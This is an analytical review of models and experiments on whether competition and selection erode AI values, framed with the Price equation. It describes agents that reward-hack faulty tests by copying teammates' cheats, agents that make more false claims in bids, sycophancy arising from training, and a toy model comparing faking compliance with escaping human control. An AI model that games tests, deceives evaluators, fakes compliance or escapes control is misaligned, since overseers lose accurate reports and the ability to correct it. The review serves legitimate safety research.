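In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith lists several ways good values could be a greater competitive disadvantage than the space example suggests. Good agents may refuse to lie or steal. They may have vulnerable humans to protect, or take time to reflect while less careful rivals act. They may also put more resources into ensuring that their successors share their values. Carlsmith worries most about what he calls "locusts", agents that value growth and consumption for their own sake. A locust would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. An agent that values making paperclips wouldn't, because it would want to keep some of the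 galaxy's matter to make them from.

This differs from an ordinary arms race, in which all sides would prefer to spend less on weapons and could in principle agree to do so. Locusts wouldn't want such an agreement, so somebody would have to stop them from arising or from growing too strong. Carlsmith is also frightened by how much central control this might require. It's unclear how much damage locusts would do. A commenter on the talk thought defenders were about 80% likely to have the advantage in space, and so estimated that leaving locusts unchecked would lose perhaps 20% of the future's value.

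The argument faces a simpler difficulty for AI agents on Earth. It works for ultimate goals, but many of the values people want in an AI are rules about how to behave while pursuing those goals. An honest agent can't copy a strategy of lying and remain honest. If all the well-meaning agents in a market start lying to keep up with their rivals, they will protect their ultimate goals from selection, but average honesty will fall, and the fall will appear in the transmission term.

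### Stability needs a model too

Rejecting one of the four premises doesn't show that AI values will be stable. Someone who forecasts stability because AI is domesticated must assume that developers and customers want the right traits, can recognize them and will keep control of copying. Someone who relies on shared strategies must assume that good agents are as capable as bad ones and that their scruples put them at almost no disadvantage. These assumptions, like Hendrycks's, are factual claims about sizes and signs.

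Both sides also argue from other species. Hendrycks describes lions that kill their rivals' cubs and cuckoos that trick other birds into raising their young. Boudry notes that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts and that viruses often become milder. These examples are evidence of what selection can do, but we can't tell from them which AI agents customers will buy.

Some of the arguments shift the burden of proof instead. According to Hendrycks, anyone who considers natural selection negligible must show either that it won't occur or that AI agents will adapt slowly, won't vary much and will face little competition. But selection could be strong and still favour values that people want. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, by which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying protection against serious harm. Boudry replies that excessive caution about nuclear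 power and genetically modified crops has itself caused deaths and damaged health. Precaution may well justify regulating AI before anyone knows the sign of the covariance, but it isn't evidence of what that sign is.

It is just as uncertain whether the covariance will persist. It may become more negative if AI systems replace people as buyers, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while companies still needed human workers, people would keep much of their influence over which agents succeed. The covariance might also shrink after a scandal or a new law, and might return once attention moved elsewhere.

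Forecasters who agree about the effect of selection can still disagree about whether honesty will rise or fall. Suppose two forecasters expect selection to lower agents' average honesty by 0.04 in each period. One trusts the developers' tests, in which retraining adds 0.05, and forecasts a net rise of 0.01. The other suspects that agents behave better in tests than in use, estimates the real gain at 0.03, and forecasts a net fall of 0.01. Both forecasts satisfy the Price equation, and only measuring the agents' honesty in use could show which is right.

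## What do explicit models of self-designing AI predict?

Hendrycks made the case for value erosion in words. In an April 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked for a model. He wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are full of models, and asked why not build one before announcing a chance of doom above 80%. He wanted the model to reflect that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days, and that they can write contracts that tie an AI's rewards to its results, as employers do with staff.

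Several such models exist, and some derive a direction in which AI values will change. In each of those, the direction depends heavily on what the modeller assumes about how an AI gets copied.

### A tree of programs

The model closest to the mathematics of the Price equation comes from Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. Models of biological evolution usually treat mutations as small, random and roughly reversible, but an AI that designs its own successor might produce one that hardly resembles it. Harris therefore places all possible programs on an infinite tree, with arrows from each program to the successors it might design and no arrows leading back.

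Two quantities drive the model. Qₙₘ is the probability that program m, if it manages to design a successor at all, designs program n. This follows mechanically from running m's code, so people can't set it. The fitness fₘ is the amount of computing power that people allocate to m's descendants, and this they can set, using test scores or their own judgement. If yₘ is the abundance of program m in one generation, the abundance of program n in the next is

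yₙ′ = Σ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ

where the sum runs over all the programs m. Cowen's first ingredient is therefore present from the start, since an AI spreads only if people give its descendants something to run on.

Harris derives the Price equation from this set-up. Its transmission term covers the differences between programs and the successors they design. If programs copied themselves exactly, that term would be zero and, by Fisher's theorem, average fitness could never fall. But designing a successor is about as far from exact copying as possible.

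The simplest case is a tree with a single line, in which each program designs exactly one possible successor. Suppose that the first three programs have fitness 1, ½ and ¼, and take fitness itself as the trait. Every generation contains only one kind of program, so nothing varies and the selection term is zero. The Price equation for the first step is

w̄Δz̄ = 0 + 1 × (½ − 1) = −½

and for the second it is

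w̄Δz̄ = 0 + ½ × (¼ − ½) = −⅛

Dividing by average fitness (1 in the first step and ½ in the second) gives falls of ½ and ¼. The whole decline comes from the transmission term. People control fitness completely here, but they have no better program to give the computing power to.

Nothing in the mathematics prevents an AI from designing successors less capable than itself. Harris admits that this seems odd, but a temporary decline could be a step towards something better.

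### What makes a lineage last

A program's own fitness is a poor guide to its long-run success, because its descendants may have very different fitness. Suppose programs A and B start in equal numbers. A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. B has a fitness of 1, but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's lineage is three times as large as B's. After three generations, B's lineage is ahead by 4 to 3, and after ten, by 512 to 3.

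Harris measures this long-run success with the **lineage exponent**. Let Zₙ(s) be the size of program n's lineage after s generations, starting from one unit. The exponent is the limit of Zₙ(s)^(1/s) as s grows. It equals the geometric mean, over the generations, of the lineage's average fitness, so it is 1 for A and 2 for B. (The limit needn't exist. If fitness alternates between 1 and 2 in blocks that get longer fast enough, the running mean never settles.)

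A lineage with a higher exponent than the rest of the population takes over. A descendant's exponent can't be higher than its ancestor's, because the descendant's lineage is part of the ancestor's, but it can be lower. In one of Harris's examples, every program has two equally likely successors, one fitter and one less fit, and the difference in fitness between a program and its successors halves each generation. The first program has fitness 1, its successors have 0.5 and 1.5, and theirs have 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75. The highest fitness any lineage can approach is 2. A single downward step permanently lowers the maximum a lineage can approach, so the population share of every lineage that has taken one tends to zero.

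Unlike the Price equation alone, this model determines every later generation from Q and f. But Q covers too many programs for anyone to write it down. Harris calculates that the number of programs that fit into one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits. Forecasting from the model therefore requires assumptions about Q that hold for all programs.

### Keeping a permanent copy

Harris proves a long-run floor on fitness for the case where every program has some minimum chance, η (eta), of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. The geometric mean of average fitness over time can't stay below ηf* in the long run, where f* is the upper limit of the fitness that programs on the tree can reach from the starting point. Average fitness itself may still never settle.

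In Harris's counterexample, the programs in a main line all have fitness 1. A share η of each one's descendants are copies of the next program in the line, and the rest start a side branch, where they are worthless (fitness 0) in even generations and mediocre in odd ones. A share η of a mediocre program's descendants are equally mediocre, and the rest are worthless. If η is ½ and mediocre programs have fitness ½, average fitness ends up alternating between 0.40 and 0.625 forever. The best programs never disappear, but they never take over, because in every generation half of their descendants are worse.

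A stronger condition, **η-locking**, does ensure convergence. Every program must have a chance of at least η of producing a *locked* copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only more locked copies. If reachable fitness also has a finite limit f*, average fitness converges to f*.

To illustrate the proof with numbers, suppose f* is 2 and η is 10%. The threshold must lie between (1 − η)f* = 1.8 and 2, and we use 1.9. The elite are the locked copies with fitness above 1.9.

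- All descendants of the elite belong to the elite. Some reachable program has a fitness above 1.9, say 1.95, and once its locked copies exist they multiply by 1.95 in every generation.
- A program outside the elite with fitness of 1.9 or less adds at most 1.9 units to the non-elite per unit of its own.
- An unlocked program with fitness above 1.9 might leave as many as 2 units. But at least 10% of them are locked copies, which join the elite, so at most 1.8 are left outside it.

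The non-elite therefore grow by a factor of at most 1.9 per generation and the elite eventually grow faster, so the elite's share approaches 100%. The same argument works for a threshold of 1.99 or 1.999, so average fitness must converge to 2, and nearly all programs end up with fitness close to 2.

The theorem doesn't specify how long this takes. If the elite in the example start at a thousandth the size of the rest and both groups grow at the rates given, the elite need about 266 generations to catch up. The theorem also implies that almost the whole population ends up locked. Locked programs design nothing new, which fits awkwardly with the idea of endless self-improvement.

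Without a limit on fitness, a new program may be so fit that it outgrows all the earlier locked copies, even though most of its own descendants have very low fitness. Low-fitness programs can then continue to make up nearly a fraction 1 − η of the population, however high average fitness rises.

### From fitness to usefulness

High fitness means only that people give a program's descendants a lot of computing power. To connect fitness with what people want, Harris gives each program a utility, adds up the utilities, and lets μ(f) be the average utility of programs with fitness f. If η-locking holds, reachable fitness has a limit, and μ is continuous (and therefore bounded), expected utility converges to μ(f*).

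That is reassuring only if μ(f*) is high. If the programs that win the most computing power are worse for people than those that win a moderate amount, the theorem predicts convergence to the worse ones. The theorem also assumes that the same fitness indicates the same average utility in generation 500 as in generation 1. If a single bad program can cause unlimited harm, μ is not bounded, and expected utility can be minus infinity even while the share of bad programs shrinks towards zero.

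Harris also models deception of evaluators. Fitness is now the sum of a part due to real capability and a part due to deception:

f = f_C + f_D

A program passes on capability and deception independently, so a deceptive AI is neither more nor less likely to design a capable successor. Under η-locking and bounded fitness, the contributions of capability and deception to fitness both converge to their maximum. For example, if capability can contribute up to 1.5 and deception up to 0.5, total fitness must approach 2. If deception kept contributing only 0.3 on average, the total couldn't exceed 1.8, so deception's contribution must also approach its maximum.

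This is a clear prediction of value erosion, but Harris assumes that deception increases fitness. If evaluators catch deceptive programs and cut off their computing power, honesty is the strategy with the highest f_D, and by the same theorem honesty spreads. The result also requires deception and capability to be independent. If every unit gained by deception meant losing two units of capability, perhaps because both need the same computing time, the fittest reachable program would not deceive at all.

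As a remedy, Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of by human judgement. An AI then gains nothing by fooling a person, but Harris concedes that it may still gain by reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the task was meant to measure. Many of the values people care about, including honesty, also have no agreed computational test, so removing human judgement could remove selection for honesty along with selection for deceit.

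*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) suggests that the effect of selection on AI beliefs depends heavily on the test used to select models. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has both a test score and a true value to the world. Models with higher average scores get copied more. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well but does harm, whether or not the model intends to deceive. When scores and values are unrelated, a quarter of all possible beliefs are deceptive, and selection raises their share to about 35%. When scores and values are perfectly correlated, no beliefs are deceptive. In a more elaborate version with mutation, deception fell significantly only when the evaluators improved and the tests also kept changing.

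### Fitness that depends on others

Harris notes that the AIs in the tree model don't communicate or form coalitions, don't adjust their designs to what other AIs or people do, and can't merge code from different lineages. These omissions are serious because the theorems treat fitness as a fixed property of each program. If two programs can help each other pass a test, the fitness of each depends on how common the other is. Even without such help, saving an old version of a program doesn't preserve its fitness, because conditions change. A locked copy of a tax program, for example, loses customers when the tax law changes.

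The remedy of choosing objective criteria for fitness depends more than the theorems do on the assumption that people control it. If AI systems started to obtain their own computing power, the same equations would hold with a different f, but nobody could choose those criteria.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) does include human responses. An AI in the model can spend a fraction c of its resources on a service to people (the "aligned" action) or put everything into its own growth. Benefits to humanity as a whole don't make alignment spread, because competing lineages share them. But copies of the same AI share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can hit them all. If people then restore the copies that helped them, providing the service protects a lineage against such failures.

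In the simplest version, failures occur in a fraction p of generations, people restore only copies that took the aligned action, and AIs can't restore themselves. A lineage that takes the aligned action with probability x has the long-run growth rate

p log(hx) + (1 − p) log[m(1 − cx)]

where h and m measure growth after a failure and in normal times. Setting the derivative to zero gives x = p/c, or 1 if p exceeds c. If failures come once in 50 generations and alignment costs 10%, selection favours being aligned 20% of the time.

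Applying the Price equation to only a few generations can mislead about the long-run direction. Suppose a lineage that helps competes with a selfish one that never does. The selfish lineage grows about 2% faster in every normal generation, so the selection term counts against alignment in 98% of generations, but the first failure wipes out the selfish lineage.

But the protection is fragile. With the same numbers, selection favours zero alignment if people identify aligned copies with less than about 86% accuracy, or if AIs can restore themselves about a fifth as well as people can. The mixture also depends on copies choosing independently. If all copies of a model act alike, as they may well do, selection favours a lineage that always does the same thing.

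Punishing selfish AIs has limits as well. In another version, evaluators misjudge 10% of the AIs and withhold some of the copies that a supposedly selfish one would have made. Real compliance costs an AI 10% of its growth, faking it costs 15%, and escaping human control costs 20%. The entries are growth relative to an AI with no costs or penalties:

| Copies withheld | Openly selfish | Compliant | Faking | Escaping |
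|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Compliance wins only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Above that range, faking does better, because the penalty also falls on compliant AIs that evaluators misjudge. Deception can therefore lose, unlike in Harris's model, but only because faking puts an AI at a greater disadvantage than complying does.

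Alignment also may not last once control ends. If full alignment reduces an AI's number of offspring by 5% and people no longer favour aligned AIs in any way, the size of an aligned lineage relative to a selfish one falls to about 8% of its starting value after 50 AI generations. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because failure rates and other quantities are hard to estimate.

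*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), a companion paper, applies the same reasoning to rules of conduct. Suppose the environment rewards finishing the task in 80% of generations and good conduct in the other 20%, and only copies that took the rewarded action reproduce. A lineage grows fastest if 80% of its copies finish the task and 20% choose good conduct, even though each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time on average. Training that rewards only task completion selects agents that always choose the task, and their lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards good conduct instead.

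### Machines that make machines

The bleakest prediction comes from an earlier market model in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024). Firms own machines, and each machine's software determines how much of its output goes into copies of itself before it makes anything for consumers. An efficient machine makes exactly one copy, to replace itself, but a copying error might create a machine that makes 1.01 copies.

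If buyers can see exactly what the software does, the market can contain the error. Machines that make too many copies fall in price, so firms give them less electricity and they don't spread. But if buyers instead see a slightly noisy signal of how many copies a machine has made, a very small error gives a machine a small advantage in copying and an even smaller penalty from lower prices, because the signal barely distinguishes that machine from the others. As the errors get smaller, the penalty shrinks much faster than the advantage. Ely and Szentes prove that in this case the only stable outcome is for machines to make only machines and people to consume nothing.

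Cowen welcomed an earlier draft in Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2023), writing that "we finally have a model of some of these claims". He suggested changing the assumption that production can expand without rising costs, adding the contracts he had asked for, and letting rogue machines compete with other machines instead of with people. The model's assumption that people can switch machines off but can't rewrite their software seems just as important. In the terms of the Price equation, it rules out retraining, the main way developers could offset selection.

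### Selection inside training

Selection can also change an AI's values before it enters any market. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the Price equation for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model produces answers and the rewarded ones are made more likely. The population is all prompt-answer pairs, weighted by their probability, and a pair's fitness is the factor by which a training step changes that probability. For a trait such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the transmission term is zero, because a given answer to a given prompt is equally sycophantic whichever version of the model produces it. Sycophancy therefore rises if it covaries positively with fitness, even if training doesn't explicitly reward it.

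They tested this on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each training prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the model earned a reward only for correct answers. When at least half of the training suggestions were right, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test.

The changes calculated from the Price equation closely matched the measured ones, but apart from sampling error they had to, because the calculation used the model's probabilities both before and after each training step. The more informative result is that rewarding the model only for correct answers made it sycophantic. To predict this, a developer would have to know how often agreeing with the user coincides with being right in the training data.

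## What has been measured in competing or interacting AI agents?

Researchers have set AI agents to compete for customers, votes and contracts, and several report that the agents became less honest. Selection against honesty requires less honest agents to leave more copies than honest ones, so a drop in honesty alone doesn't show it. Most of these experiments retrain an agent or let it rewrite its own instructions, without copying any agents, so any resulting change in honesty belongs in the Price equation's transmission term.

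### Training on the winning pitch

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to please an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories, with two versions of each text. Twenty people simulated by another language model chose between the versions, and El and Zou then trained each model on its winning versions. In the variant shown here, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. A separate model checked the texts for false claims.

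| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained version | Texts with false claims, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases and less common in the other. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. The abstract sounds more dramatic, partly because it reports relative changes. Its "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, and the abstract pairs it with a sales gain from a different training method.

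The trained and untrained versions differ only in training, so training did change the models. But El and Zou did not compare them with models trained on randomly chosen texts, so some of the change might come from the extra training rather than the audience's taste.

The false claims probably didn't win many customers, either. In Llama's sales pitches, they became more common by 0.32 percentage points. Even if every additional misleading pitch won, and an honest pitch in its place would have won half the time, the win rate would rise by only 0.16 points, but it rose by 5.9. Nearly all of the gain must have come from something else in the writing, and the false claims may have been a side effect, like the sycophancy that Soubki and colleagues produced by rewarding correct answers. By the same reasoning, false claims could explain at most about a fifth of the gain for Qwen's social media posts.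 Human participants also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons, but we can't tell from this whether they were rewarding the false claims or the livelier style.

In this experiment, a new version of each model replaces the old one, and no model gains users at a rival's expense. If the members of the population are models, the Price equation's selection term is therefore zero and the whole change is transmission. (If the members are texts, training on the winners counts as selection.) The experiment is evidence about how developers might change their own agents by training them on sales figures. It doesn't show whether the more deceptive agents would then take over the market. Qwen's results give a reason to doubt that they would, because its sales pitches became 40% more likely to mislead but won only 50.5% of their contests.

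### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), a proposal for penalizing dishonest sellers, describes a recurring finding that AI agents in markets behave worse once honesty and payoff diverge. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) give one of the more detailed examples in *Evolving Deception*. Their agents bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each agent had a private description of its true abilities. The client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the agent claimed, while an auditor, also played by GPT-4o, saw both the claims and the description. After one session, each agent reflected on the result and rewrote its own instructions.

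When the original instructions didn't mention deception, the rewriting raised GPT-5's win rate from 6% to 48% and the share of its turns that contained false claims from 64% to 78%. The other five models also won more and deceived more.

Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which normally means one that a rare alternative can't displace. Their experiment didn't test this, because losing agents didn't disappear, winners left no copies, and each agent rewrote its instructions only once. The rewriting, like El and Zou's training, is change within a lineage.

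It is also unclear how much the deception contributed to the winning, because the rewritten instructions could have improved the bids in other ways. Harris's prediction that deception spreads holds only if deception adds to fitness, and one comparison in this study suggests that it may not. Before any rewriting, Ying and colleagues told some agents they were allowed to deceive. Those agents made false claims in more of their turns, but their win rates in bidding with several rounds of argument were the same or lower in all seven pairings of models.

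Another comparison suggests the opposite. Ying and colleagues steered some agents towards honesty and others towards deception as the agents' instructions were rewritten, then tested them in nine new scenarios. The Qwen agent steered towards deception won every contract, while the one steered towards honesty won 67%. In the main experiment, Gemini won every contract when steered towards honesty, but the auditor still found false claims in about 40% of its turns.

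### Cheating copied from a teammate

A value can also erode because agents imitate each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. Agents were told not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In many of the experiments, they could also read a record of their teammates' submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected by an automatic check.

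Adding one accepted cheat to this record raised cheating from 44% to 96% in one OpenAI model, from 9% to 86% in a second and from 17% to 58% in a third. Vaid decided which agents saw the cheat, so the increases can be attributed to seeing it. Adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw one still cheated. Unlike the other models, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

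Vaid's best-known comparison is weaker evidence. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But agents in the same network also had the same problem and the same warnings, if any, and both affected how much agents cheated. On the second problem Vaid used in the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Confounding could therefore explain some of the gap between 44% and 2%.

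How does imitation fit into the Price equation? Suppose one of ten agents cheats in one round and four cheat in the next, so the average of a trait scored 1 for cheating rises from 0.1 to 0.4. We can count this in two ways:

| Members of the population | Fitness | Selection term | Transmission term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 1 for each agent | 0 | +0.3 |
| Solutions | 4 for the cheat, ⅔ on average for each honest solution | +0.3 | 0 |

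If the members are agents, each agent has one successor, itself, so the whole rise comes from agents changing their behaviour. If the members are solutions, each act of copying produces a descendant, as each learner counted towards a singer's fitness in Nettle's simulations. The cheating solution then has four descendants, and the nine honest solutions have six between them.

Counting solutions requires knowing which earlier solution each agent followed. Vaid's agents could often see several, and in the experiment that checked, every agent that cheated had written original code. An agent that cheats when the record is empty has no parent solution. Counting solutions is therefore harder to apply than the first way of counting, although it is closer to what people mean when they say that cheating "spreads".

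By either method, the cheaters gained no customers, money or computing power. They resemble a developer that imitates a less honest rival. The habit also passed poorly to new agents. Within one conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those who hadn't, but when a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

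### Agents that go bankrupt

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, copied agents according to their success. Twenty agents answered one arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds. All ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. Every answer earned 100 units of money, right or wrong. One market fined an agent 500 units for a wrong answer, and another charged 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) that the agent wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using a reworded copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable agents. In a control condition without money, the researchers replaced two agents at random each round.

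| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Nobody told the agents the rules or how they were doing, so they couldn't plan for either market. No rule in the second market penalized accuracy, but accuracy fell sharply there because agents that wrote out their working were both more accurate and more expensive. The surviving instructions included "You are a silent calculator".

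The control condition matters because rewording can change accuracy by itself. With random replacement, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. This could be chance (p = 0.117 after correction for multiple tests), but it suggests that the transmission term was positive. If so, selection in the token market outweighed the improvement from rewording, while in the market with fines rewording added to the gain. Subtracting 67 from 94 doesn't give the effect of selection, because the market with fines replaced only 0.74 agents per round on average and so had far fewer rewordings than the control condition.

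This is the clearest demonstration so far that market selection can make AI agents worse. However, it concerns accuracy, not honesty, and wrong answers earned full price in the harmful market. That may describe some real markets where buyers can't check what they get, but it would poorly describe a company that tests software before paying for it.

Other simulations favour the values people want. In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), language-model agents with different moral dispositions lived in a simulated hunter-gatherer society. Across 20 runs, cooperation helped agents survive and selfish agents did badly. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) had agents play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. When successful types replaced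 unsuccessful ones, 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt showed a bias towards cooperation.

Which type of AI agent succeeds can depend on the game. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), a cooperative type succeeded in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but another type dominated in a game about collecting coins. The paper measured each type's payoffs, then calculated how selection would change the mix of types if they grew in proportion to those payoffs and copied themselves exactly. This leaves open whether payoffs determine copying in any real market.

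### What do buyers reward?

The sign of the covariance in a real market depends on customers, and the best experimental evidence about them concerns sycophancy. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to discuss a personal matter with three unlabelled AI systems in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. One system affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they most wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

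If three equally popular assistants grew in proportion to these choices, the sycophantic assistant's share would rise from 33% to 55%, which gives a selection term of about +0.21 for sycophancy. That is very strong selection, but it comes from one choice after a few short conversations, with no price involved. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also found that people trusted a sycophantic model more and rated the quality of its answers 9% higher.

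In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave participants one of four versions of the same model to discuss policy with or to comment on their emails. One version was told to put accuracy first, two were told to be sycophantic to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. When users pushed back in a separate test, the accuracy-first version gave correct answers 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60% and the most sycophantic version 9%. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one.

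So customers may punish an AI that holds its ground without rewarding one that flatters them more than usual. But each study had about 50 people per version and could easily have missed a modest reward. If the pattern is real, a straight line through the four versions would describe it poorly, and selection for sycophancy would weaken once most assistants were as agreeable as the ordinary version.

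Ratings don't measure purchases or use, and data on use are harder to interpret. According to Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026), Grok's share of the US chatbot market rose from 14% in December 2025 to 17.8% in January 2026, while people were using it to make sexualized images of women and children without consent. The scandal evidently didn't drive away enough users to stop Grok's growth. It may not have caused any of that growth, because the share had already climbed from 1.9% to 14% over the previous year.

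A few weeks later, some customers seemed to reward restraint. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to loosen safeguards on the military use of Claude, and OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. Sensor Tower's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge amidst deal with US Department of War* (2026) reports that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% in one day. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that Claude became the most downloaded app in the country. Given the timing, the dispute probably caused the jump. But if one user in 1,000 normally deletes the app each day, a 295% rise brings that to about four in 1,000, which hardly changes market share unless it continues.

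These customers were also reacting to the companies' conduct, not to the models' honesty. Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract over the same refusal that attracted them. The selection term adds up the choices of all buyers, so its sign depends on each group's share of total use.

### What a real decomposition would need

To apply the Price equation to the AI agents in use, a researcher would need to measure a value such as honesty with the same test each time. If the test becomes harder between two dates, every model's score falls, and the fall looks like transmission. Developers also withdraw old models, so the researcher would need to test them while they are still available, preferably under normal conditions of use.

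Each model's share of use is easier to measure, at least in part. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) compiled usage by model from OpenRouter, a service through which software developers reach many companies' models. OpenRouter's traffic grew from about 50 billion to over 250 billion tokens a day during the period studied. These data leave out people who use the companies' own apps. A model's share of tokens also rises when it starts writing longer answers, even if it gains no users.

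Records of descent could be the hardest data to get. Suppose companies A and B each have half the market, with models that score 0.9 and 0.6 for honesty. A then replaces its model with one that scores 0.7, and the market shares stay the same. The average score falls from 0.75 to 0.65. If the new model descends from A's old one, the selection term is zero and the transmission term is −0.10. If A instead trained the new model on the outputs of B's model, we could say that A's old model left no descendants and B's left two, counting its own continuation. The selection term is then −0.15 and the transmission term is +0.05. Unless A discloses how it made the model, an outsider can't tell which split is appropriate.

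Measuring the covariance over one period wouldn't be enough either, because the argument for value erosion depends on it staying negative. With only a few large developers, a single negative value could easily be due to luck or a confounder such as money.

Nobody seems to have published a Price equation decomposition for AI agents competing in a market, real or simulated. The closest work, by Soubki and colleagues, is on selection among a model's answers during training. They tracked sycophancy and 15 features of the model's internal activity. They froze the parts of the network that produce those features so that the transmission term would be zero.

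Pilgrim and colleagues collected most of the data needed to split the change in agents' mean accuracy into selection and transmission terms. They recorded who descended from whom over 25 rounds and published the instructions, transcripts and code. In each round, a surviving agent has a fitness of 1 plus the number of new agents copied from it, and a bankrupt agent has a fitness of 0. For example, suppose two of 20 agents go bankrupt, each with an accuracy of 0.7, and are replaced by reworded copies of an agent with an accuracy of 0.1. The selection term is (2 × 0.1 − 2 × 0.7)/20 = −0.06. If the rewording raises the copies' accuracy to 0.2, the transmission term is 2 × (0.2 − 0.1)/20 = +0.01.

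The published scores are too noisy for this, because each agent answered only one problem per round. In the market with fines, agents go bankrupt only right after a wrong answer, so the scores from that round would exaggerate the selection for accuracy. Running all 1,751 sets of instructions on the same few hundred problems would fix this.
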